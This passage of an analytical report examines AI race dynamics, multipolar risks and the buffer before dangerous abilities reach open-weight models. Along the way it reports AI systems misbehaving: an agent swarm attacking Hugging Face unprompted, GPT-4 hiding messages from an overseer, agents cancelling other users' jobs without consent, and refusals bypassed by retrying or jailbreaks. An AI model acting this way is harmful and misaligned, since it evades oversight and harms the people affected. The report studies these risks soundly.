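Roussel and colleagues name four "worlds" after the stable outcomes. In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, both could end up racing or both could end up pausing, depending on what each expects the other to do. In Subversion, the leading state pauses and the trailing state races. In Safe Harmony, both pause.

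| Cost of losing control | Equal states | One state ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 2 | Trust | Subversion |
| 5 | Trust | Safe Harmony |
| 10 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

A front-runner with a lead of 0.2 wins 88% of the time if both developers make the same choice. Once the cost exceeds 1.4, it pauses whatever its rival does, even though its chance of winning falls to 62% if the laggard races. The laggard joins the pause only when the cost exceeds 3.6, because racing against a paused front-runner more than triples its chance of winning, from 12% to 38%.

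Whether a close race is worse therefore depends on the cost. At a cost of 2, equal states could agree to pause, but a state that was clearly behind would refuse. At a cost of 5, a clear leader and the state behind it would both pause, while equal states might both race because they mistrust each other.

The thresholds fall when winning matters less. If *W* drops from 1 to 0.7, equal states would join each other's pause once the cost reaches 0.8 instead of 1.6. Doubling the uncertainty has almost the same effect.

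Governments respond to the danger they perceive, and Roussel and colleagues think that perceived danger has been rising since 2023. They point to polls, expert warnings, international summits and the new government institutes for AI safety. These are good evidence of concern but weaker evidence that a superpower would slow down its AI development. According to the *Triple Risk* paper, the Trump administration has pursued "global AI dominance" while showing little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

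### How a growing lead could cause a war

In both models, rivals can only speed up or slow down, but a real state that is falling behind could also attack. The *Triple Risk* paper, from October 2026, warns of three dangers in a race between the United States and China: that the other side wins, that the race causes a war, and that humans lose control of AI.

War would be a danger even if every developer were careful. A state that expects its rival to become much stronger has a reason to fight before that happens, and states have started wars out of this fear. Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is an obvious place for such a war to begin.

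There are good reasons to doubt that governments would attack a rival's AI project. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and cyberattacks might not stop the project. A government also seems unlikely to bomb a nuclear power's data centres over research that looks harmless. These doubts would be weaker if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. The United States accepted some risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and either it or China might accept such a risk if the alternative were permanent domination by the other.

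Planes and missiles are also easier to count than AI capabilities, so two governments could look at the same evidence, each conclude that it would win, and go to war. This counts against the finding that ignorance makes a race safer. Rivals who know less about each other may cut fewer corners in developing AI, but they are more likely to misjudge who would win a war.

Aschenbrenner's plan has this problem, because a rival might fight to prevent a lead long enough to spend on safety. He assumed that the United States could reach superintelligence without China striking first and would then want to use its lead for safety. The *Triple Risk* paper questions both assumptions. It also finds little sign that China is racing towards superintelligence yet, and warns that American talk of a race could persuade China to start.

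### Anthropic's promises and its delay

Anthropic has made some of its safety promises depend on what its rivals do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed in 2023 to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It replaced that promise in February 2026. In its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet.

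The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also lists commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
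| All competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | To match or exceed their protections, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a clearly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" roughly means AI that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or that has helped double the pace of AI progress, with further acceleration likely. METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic suggests that this is no longer a remote possibility.

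The table has no row for a close race against careless competitors, the most dangerous situation in Armstrong and colleagues' model. For that case Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause. Its promise to delay while it is ahead ends when it loses its lead, much as the leader's safety level in the model depends on its lead. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz complains that the company no longer commits to holding back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first. Anthropic could still be just as careful in practice, but competitors and governments have less assurance that it will be.

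Tight schedules can also affect safety tests. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) says that in 2024 it finished one round of safety evaluations three days late. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. The longer interval allowed for more thorough testing in each round, but it also meant that models could change more between rounds.

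The best evidence that a close race does not rule out caution is Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to postpone pretraining of its next frontier model from that month to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" when American rivals are so close. The company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. It moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to alignment and other projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It has also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

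Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. If it finished four such models a year, it would give up at most eight weeks of using them for that research each year.

No rival had promised to do the same. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident at Anthropic prompted the delay. But an accident at OpenAI had already changed Amodei's mind about speed by raising his estimate of what Roussel and colleagues call *C*. In September he cited a swarm of OpenAI's agents that had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

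The delay is still short compared with the year or two that Amodei wants. Outsiders also can't tell how much of the delay the company would have needed anyway, for instance to prepare its chips or data.

### Can competition reward caution?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that commercial competition can push developers to cut corners, but thinks it can also push them to be careful. He asked new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and writes that after a few did, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect among customers and in the media, and calls this a "Race to the Top".

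Armstrong and colleagues' model can show how much this might help. If the talent and customers attracted by safety make up for half the ground a team loses by taking precautions, its score is *c − s/2*. With *μ* = 2, an enmity of 1 and public capabilities, the chance of disaster then falls from 42% to 23% for two teams, and from 67% to 45% for five. Rewards of this size would reduce the risk considerably, but a close race would still be dangerous.

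The evidence that such rewards exist is thin. Amodei's account comes from a company that benefits from its reputation for safety. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay, so investors did not punish it immediately. But one day's trading cannot show how they would react if a rival used the six weeks to take Anthropic's customers. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails, though supporting rules for everyone is a smaller sacrifice than delaying a model.

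Amodei also admits that the Race to the Top works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race towards safety. He doubts that the extra influence of being in front is worth the extra speed, since a company in second place can also set a good example. He also suspects that some recruits praise Anthropic's practices mainly to show that they would fit in.

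Competition probably improves safety most where customers can see the results. A bank will pay more for an agent that doesn't delete its files or leak its data, and it can switch suppliers if the agent does either. It has much less reason to pay for protection against a biological attack or an AI takeover, because most of the harm would fall on other people and the bank can't easily tell which developer has better safeguards.

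Liability could make developers pay for some of the harm they cause others. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every safety law. He and Mowshowitz agree that liability alone would not be enough. A court can't take more than a company owns, so once the damages are large enough to bankrupt the company, a larger disaster costs it nothing more, and the courts themselves might not survive the worst disasters.

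## Would many powerful AI systems be safer than one?

A race can make developers careless, but if several of them reach superhuman AI, each has a reason to stop the others from taking over. Rivals are probably good protection against a seizure of power, but they are much worse protection against somebody who only wants to cause damage. They could also fight one another, or compete so hard that people lose control of all their systems.

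### Rivals as a check on power

Anyone who wants to seize a country needs soldiers and officials to follow orders, and a coup can fail because too many of them refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for Forethought, that AI able to do these people's jobs would remove this obstacle. They worry about AI systems that are loyal to one leader instead of the law, loyalties that somebody has secretly trained into a model, and a small group having exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

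Exclusive access ends once a second developer has comparable AI. Opponents of a coup can then use AI that is equally good at strategy and hacking, and an army can use one company's model to check another's for hidden loyalties. Independent developers may also make different mistakes, so a training error that turns one company's AI against people might not affect the others.

The risk of a coup, though, depends on how many independent powers there are inside a country. Even if the United States and China held each other in check, a leader in either country could use the army's AI against the citizens. Having rival AI companies would not help much either if the army bought all its AI from one of them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend giving several independent bodies access to powerful AI, which is a much smaller step than giving it to everyone.

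### The chance that at least one system is dangerous

More systems also mean more chances for something to go wrong. Suppose each of *n* systems has a probability *p* of being dangerous, either because it has harmful goals or because its owner does. If these chances are independent, all the systems are safe with probability *(1 − p)^n*, so the chance that at least one is dangerous is

*1 − (1 − p)^n*.

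If each system independently has a 10% chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one is dangerous is 10% with one system, 27% with three and 65% with ten. If a single dangerous system is enough to cause a disaster, ten systems are far riskier than one.

But if one of ten systems were dangerous, the other nine could try to stop it. The table shows how much the risk depends on how many dangerous systems the safe ones can handle. With only one system, the risk is always 10% because there is no other system to contain it.

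| When a disaster happens | 1 system | 3 systems | 10 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any system is dangerous | 10% | 27% | 65% |
| At least two are dangerous | 10% | 3% | 26% |
| At least half are dangerous | 10% | 3% | 0.2% |
| All systems share the same flaw | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Containment may also work only some of the time. If the others stop each dangerous system with probability *c*, the risk becomes *1 − (1 − p(1 − c))^n*. To make three systems as safe as one, containment has to work about two-thirds of the time. For ten systems, it has to work about 90% of the time.

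If the risk comes entirely from a flaw that all the systems might share, they are either all safe or all dangerous, and the number of systems makes no difference. A partly shared risk is more realistic. For example, each system might have a 10% chance of being dangerous, with half of that risk coming from a shared flaw and the rest independent. The chance that at least half of ten systems are dangerous would then be 5%, compared with 0.2% if all the risk were independent. Adding more systems could not lower it below 5%.

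AI systems from different developers are likely to share flaws, because developers use similar methods and data suppliers, and some distil one another's models. Ten products built on the same open-weight model are more like one system than ten independent ones. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that shared failures are hard to notice, because when several systems make the same mistake, their agreement makes it look correct.

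The calculation also assumes that *p* stays the same however many developers there are, though a close race could raise it. If racing doubled *p* to 0.2, three systems would have a 10.4% risk even if any two safe ones could restrain a dangerous third. That is about the same as the 10% risk from a single carefully built system.

### Could the others contain it?

An AI trying to rule has to defeat all its rivals and prevent them from regaining power. If it has only a tenth of the world's computing power, it will probably lose. An AI or a person trying only to cause damage needs to succeed just once, so a balance of power does much less to stop them.

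Whether defenders could keep up depends partly on how good everyone's tools are. Suppose a program has 20 flaws. The defender's AI searches first, finds each flaw with probability *d*, and fixes what it finds. An attacker with an equally good AI then searches for the remaining flaws and finds at least one with probability *1 − (1 − d(1 − d))^20*.

| Chance of finding each flaw | Success for one attacker | Success for at least one of ten attackers |
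|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 86% |
| 50% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 99% | 18% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% | 2% |

As everyone's tools improve, attackers therefore benefit at first and defenders later. Once the tools find nearly every flaw, it hardly matters how many attackers have them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's expectation that attackers will win fits the period in between, when the two sides tend to find different flaws. If both sides use the same model, they may find mostly the same flaws, which favours whoever searches first. In practice, defenders also have to install each fix on every machine before attackers exploit the flaw.

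Biology is less favourable to the defender. An attacker needs to release a virus only once, but a defender has to detect it, design a vaccine, and then manufacture and deliver billions of doses. Equally capable AI could speed up both sides' design work without speeding up vaccine manufacturing as much. The threat of retaliation can deter a state with cities to lose, but it does little to deter an attacker nobody can identify.

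The other AI systems may also not try to contain a dangerous one, and rivalry between AI systems protects people only if some of the systems are working for people. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a future in which three automated organisations cover the Earth with factories. Humans die out even though the organisations agree to divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors to avoid fighting.

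*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) collects evidence that AI systems can cooperate even when their owners don't want them to. German petrol stations widely adopted adaptive pricing software in 2017, and adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors, probably because the programs had learned not to undercut each other. In a 2024 experiment, GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model without an equally capable overseer noticing 26% of the time, compared with 18% for the weaker GPT-3.5. Today's models are much more capable than the systems in these examples. Cooperation might be especially easy between systems derived from the same model, since each can predict what the other will do.

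On the other side, *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) found that teams of AI agents lost little performance when one member had instructions to sabotage their work. The members tended to compromise, which reduced the saboteur's influence but also kept the team from following its best member. This is weak evidence about containment, because a superhuman AI trying to escape control could do much more than make bad arguments to its teammates.

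### War and extortion

Even if every AI system faithfully serves its owner, the owners may fight. Hammond and colleagues stress that alignment alone can't prevent conflict between people whose interests differ. Suppose two states are in dispute over something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If both believe that state A has a 60% chance of winning, A expects to gain 50 from war and B expects 30, so any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than war. If each believes its own chance is 70%, each expects to gain 60 from war, and no split can give both that much.

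Better AI would not automatically solve this. It could estimate each side's chances more accurately, but each side would still have a reason to hide its weaknesses and exaggerate its strengths. AI could also make extortion easier, for instance by letting one company or state cripple another's computers and demand concessions. Hammond and colleagues expect such attacks to become cheaper, more common and perhaps harder to detect if AI improves hacking faster than defence.

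AI could also help keep the peace by searching for compromises that human negotiators miss, mediating between the parties, or monitoring whether they keep an agreement. Two AI systems might be able to prove to each other how they will behave, which human governments can't do, though most of the work on this is still theoretical.

Speed is another danger. Critch imagines two countries whose AI systems monitor each other's weapons and automatically retaliate with everything they have. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In another version, humans give the final order, but the result is the same because their instructions are to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack. Both wars result from mutual deterrence combined with a false alarm, and neither requires an AI with its own goals.

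Experiments from 2024 suggested the same thing. Rivera and colleagues put AI agents in charge of eight simulated nations, and all five language models they tested escalated conflicts to some degree, even from a neutral start. Newer models may behave quite differently, so these results are mostly a reason to repeat the tests on them.

### Competition that pushes people out

People could also lose control without a war or a coup. In Critch's best-known story, the "production web", competing companies adopt AI that manages their staff and makes business decisions, and companies that automate less fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, too fast for regulators to follow. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so it is hard to prove in court that anyone has suffered harm. By the time people realise that the companies no longer serve them, they depend on the companies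 too much to shut them down. Production eventually uses up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need.

In other versions of the story, AI replaces engineers before managers, or the banks automate and keep up with the companies, but the ending is the same. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, which continues regardless of which participants carry out its steps. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example, because it will get there even if someone else takes the lead. Fixing or shutting down one company's AI would not be enough, because a competitor's AI would take its place.

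The story's weak point is that it doesn't explain why the owners would let this happen. If each company's AI does what its shareholders want, the shareholders can spend their profits on farmland and clean water, and keeping humans alive would cost a tiny fraction of what such a rich economy produces.

The story is more convincing if human supervision slows companies down. Suppose a company grows by 50% a year when its board reviews important decisions and by 60% when it doesn't. If two companies start out the same size and only one is supervised, the unsupervised one will be twice as large after 11 years. Every board might prefer that all boards keep their reviews, but none wants to be the only one that does. The outcome then depends on whether companies and governments can agree on limits, and AI that serves its owners well might help them do so.

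*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from companies to whole societies. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people. About 60% of American output pays for labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI does most of the work, pays most of the taxes and runs the police, every state could become less responsive to its citizens for the same reason.

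Competition speeds this up, because a company or country that keeps people in charge risks losing to one that doesn't. A single dominant power would not face this pressure and could keep humans in important roles. But it would need its citizens just as little, which is also why Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear coups. The argument therefore only partly favours a single system, since people lose their bargaining power either way.

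*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts like this one assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. Unrest or an economic crisis could interrupt progress in one country, but if several countries were leading, that would not stop the others.

### Experiments with groups of AI agents

The probability calculation assumes that danger comes from individual systems. Two experiments from 2026 suggest that a group can do badly even when each member would behave well on its own.

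*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving several users with a team in which each user had their own agent. It tested up to five models on 77 scenarios in four settings. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, four programmers had to get their fixes into a shared project before a deadline. In a third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic. The table gives the results for two Claude models when the agents in a team could message one another.

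| Setting and measure | Opus 5, one shared agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one shared agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software deadline: share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, with patients' details spread over several calls: successful bookings | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |

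In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and the shared agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. In the teams, the request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but often only after that agent had checked its messages for the last time and was about to place it.

Many agents in large teams did nothing. In the computing setting, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Others were too aggressive. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more value overall. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents that respect a shared resource quickly lose out to agents that don't, and concludes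 that a shared authority has to enforce limits on its use.

In the computing setting, a team leader told to rank jobs by value closed the gap for teams of four and eight. Rival states have nobody who could appoint such a leader. At the clinic, common instructions were enough without a leader. Opus 5 teams succeeded 95% of the time when every agent followed the same booking rules, compared with 84% for the shared agent without those rules.

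These experiments measured how well groups shared scarce resources, and nobody in them was trying to seize power. The single agent could see every user's request and had no reason to favour any user, whereas a real company or government that controlled the only superhuman AI might well favour itself. Paliskara and colleagues also used a Claude model to judge whether agents had consented, and did not check its judgements against human ones.

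The other experiment tested teams whose members all had the same goal. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave a programming job either to one agent or to a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One job was to write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between lives and money. The researchers ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times.

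When teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents wrote programs to detect sepsis, the programs caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than programs written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only about 5 for the older Opus 4.1. On a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. So a more capable model does not reliably make a safer team, and a good result on one task is weak evidence of a good result on another.

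Teams seem to have done worse in the sepsis task mainly because no agent took responsibility for the whole program. Agents in teams tested it less often, and when they noticed that it would miss sick patients, they were less likely to fix it. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. The gap fell to 4 points once the analysis accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. The evidence for this explanation was much weaker in the news task.

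This is a bad sign for containment, which relies on other systems to notice a problem and act. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with the power to change anything, and to give every agent a written safety specification.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and their agents were teammates. Rival companies and states have stronger reasons to watch one another, so they might notice a dangerous system sooner than these teams noticed a dangerous program. The rivals would still have to decide who should act, and none would have the authority to repair another's system.

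## What can be done before a dangerous capability becomes freely available?

When a closed model is the first to have a dangerous ability, its developer can limit who can use that ability until an open-weight model has it too. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. During this time, governments and companies know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do, and can prepare.

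The developer of a closed model runs every copy of it, so the developer can watch for suspicious requests, ban users, improve its filters and take the model offline. AISI points out that publishing the weights permanently ends these controls, because people can copy the model and run it on private machines. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, but anyone who has the weights can often train the refusals away. Retraining may not even be necessary. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers got past this by trying again a few times.

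The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many subjects) in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can fix these weaknesses for every user, but Z.ai can't fix copies of GLM-5.2 that people have already downloaded.

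### Why not stop the spread altogether?

Toner was responding to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. Toner doesn't object to these measures in themselves, but thinks they cannot work for long against misuse, because any given level of ability keeps getting cheaper to reach. A government can find the few organisations able to train the world's best model, since that takes more chips every year, but training a model that can help a beginner attack a power grid takes fewer chips every year.

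At the rate that Pilz and colleagues found, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $2 million to train in three years. Running it would also get easier. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. A government that wanted to stop the spread would have to watch a few data centres at first and people's home computers later. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute compares this with controlling nuclear weapons. That took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it was feasible only because a bomb needs enriched uranium.

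Toner would rather use the buffer well and make it longer. Delaying open releases makes it end later, and forecasting a dangerous ability before any model has it makes it start earlier. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues also argue for this kind of preparation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an ability that has already spread to a given extent, and think it becomes more important as the number of developers grows.

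### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

The clearest example of a buffer so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says this was because no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Anthropic gave about 50 partners access so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, it later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

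In the first weeks, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical. The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Epoch AI found that 21 major software organisations disclosed more than 3.5 times as many serious flaws in June as in the highest month before the Mythos announcement. Some of that increase may be because more people were looking for flaws.

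Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain and most companies depend on, has been much slower to benefit. Anthropic scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and publishes running totals of the vulnerabilities it has reported. The May figures below come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026). The last two rows are calculated from these figures.

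| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and fixed about three. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the reports they already have. The real backlog is probably smaller, because Anthropic misses some unannounced patches and because some of the over 3,000 reports it sent without an outside check are wrong. On the other hand, Anthropic's models had flagged almost 38,000 possible flaws by November, and outside experts had reviewed only 6,376 of them, confirming 94%.

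Too few people are available to fix software flaws. A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies that fix their own code don't have to wait for a volunteer, and Anthropic's business customers used the public model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Several security experts distrust these numbers. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Anthropic's public records about five months into the project. Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, but the maintainers who rated the same flaws agreed on only 51.3%. Anthropic's headline count was 421 patches, but its detailed list had 202. In 18 cases, someone had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) also called the low number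 of patches suspicious and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

That last claim is hard to reconcile with the tests by AISI, which counted the improvement in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest it had seen. The doubts about the patches matter more, because even if Anthropic's highest figure is right, the buffer led to only hundreds of known fixes in open-source projects when thousands were needed. Large companies and their users got most of the benefit.

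### How long the buffer lasted

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would publish the weights two weeks later, so the buffer lasted a little under five months. Fasano and colleagues consider GLM-5.3 the end of the head start that Anthropic had given defenders. In their simulated attacks, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with safeguards.

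The buffer is longer if an open model has to match the closed one overall. Barry measured a lag of six to seven months, which puts GLM-5.3 level with closed models from early 2026, before the Mythos announcement. So although GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, it had probably not matched Mythos Preview overall. The shorter figure is the better guide for somebody protecting a network, because an attacker only needs a model that is good enough for the attack.

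Defenders also lost the six weeks between the model's first use inside Anthropic and its announcement. Attackers act quickly. About a week after Z.ai released the earlier GLM-5.2, hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy it was to jailbreak, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

### When a fix helps the attacker

Publishing a fix also shows attackers what was broken, and users stay exposed until they receive the update. Security experts call this interval the patch gap. This gap used to be fairly safe, because few people had the skill to work backwards from a fix to an attack. By June 2026, Anthropic had shown that Mythos Preview could work out attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes.

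In October an open-weight model could also build working exploits from public security fixes. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each of six recent Firefox versions came out. The model compromised all six. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took at most 48 hours, while Firefox ships updates weekly. Neither the companies hosting the model nor its developer, Z.ai, stopped the work.

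The researchers spent over $100,000 on the whole experiment, far more than the $1,000 figure suggests, much of it on preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. The attacks on the latest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. They spent about as much attacking Google's Chrome and failed, though they think a stronger open model might succeed.

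If defenders use a buffer to find thousands of flaws and publish the fixes, but users wait weeks for the updates, the defenders may help attackers more than if they had found fewer flaws. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and then to ship them faster. That is difficult for open-source projects, because anyone can read their code as it changes.

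Open models could let many more groups carry out attacks like these. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged in an assessment of the cyber threat up to 2027 that capable open models probably make it easier to build AI tools for both attack and defence.

Some defences help even when a fix arrives late. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login and full records of network activity. An organisation can put these in place before a dangerous capability becomes freely available, without access to a frontier model.

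### Biology needs earlier warning

A software company can send the same fix to a billion devices within days, but protecting a billion people from a virus takes far longer. The first Covid-19 vaccines won approval a record 11 months or so after scientists published the virus's genome, and most of the world's population waited longer for a dose. Nobody can test a vaccine against a new virus before the virus exists, so even a long buffer before the capability becomes freely available would not allow a tested vaccine to be ready in advance.

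Governments can use the time to build more general defences. Toner, who stresses that she is not a biosecurity expert, suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring, and developing drugs and vaccines that work against many viruses. She also suggests building factories that can switch quickly to making a new vaccine.

Suppose a defence takes *A* months to build, open models trail closed ones by *L* months, and a forecast lets work start *W* months before the first closed model has the dangerous ability. The country is then exposed for

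*A − L − W* months,

or not at all if the result is negative. If a thorough system for screening DNA orders takes two years and the lag is six months, a country that waits for the first closed model is exposed for 18 months. Persuading open developers to wait another three months would cut this to 15. Starting a year earlier, on the strength of a forecast, would cut it to six.

A lag of four to eight months allows time for 17 to 35 weekly browser updates. A bank could test its main systems and fix the worst problems in that time, but a hospital probably couldn't replace old equipment that it can't take offline. Within eight months, a government could prepare for biological threats by buying masks and expanding its existing monitoring, but it could hardly develop a new antiviral drug or build a vaccine factory.

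Much of the buffer period in biology may already have passed. Toner thought it began when companies could clearly see the danger coming, and cited OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on both biology and hacking. But making a weapon is much harder than scoring well on a biology test, because it also takes materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. Screening and other physical controls may therefore still work after a capable model is freely available.

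### What open developers can still do

A developer can try to leave the dangerous skill out of the model. Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro and published an unusually direct comparison. Andreas Maier explains in the newsletter article *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that Moonshot had noticed the model getting steadily better at hacking as the company increased its later training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security exercises in the model's practice tasks. It removed both for the open release but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

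Moonshot then tested the model on turning recently disclosed flaws into working attacks. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81.0%. The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still usually succeeded. An attacker can also try more often. If all the tasks were equally hard and each attempt were independent, the released model would need four or five attempts to match what the other version did in three.

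This is decent evidence that removing the data has some effect, since the two versions differ mainly in that respect. It also suggests that much of the skill comes from being good at programming, which no developer wants to remove. But the test is Moonshot's own and unpublished, so outsiders can't check the result. The tasks started from a known flaw and a hint, so they are weak evidence of whether the model can find new flaws. They also don't show how easily somebody with the weights could restore the missing skill with further training.

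Moonshot also stated the principle that open weights should not push the frontier of hacking ability forward. It says Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The principle keeps the most dangerous model from being free to download, but sets no limit on how dangerous a free model may become. If closed models could do something catastrophic, the principle would allow an open model with the same ability three months later. A fixed limit would protect people better, though a developer that kept to one would eventually fall behind its competitors.

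Testing before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because the developer can't correct a mistake afterwards. A useful test has to measure what the model can do with its safeguards removed. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 for two weeks before publishing the weights. Baptista and Chen add that the company trained the model to reject malicious tasks and built systems to screen requests and monitor its work. Only the training is part of the published weights, and Fasano and colleagues' results show that the safeguards did little to hold back a determined user.

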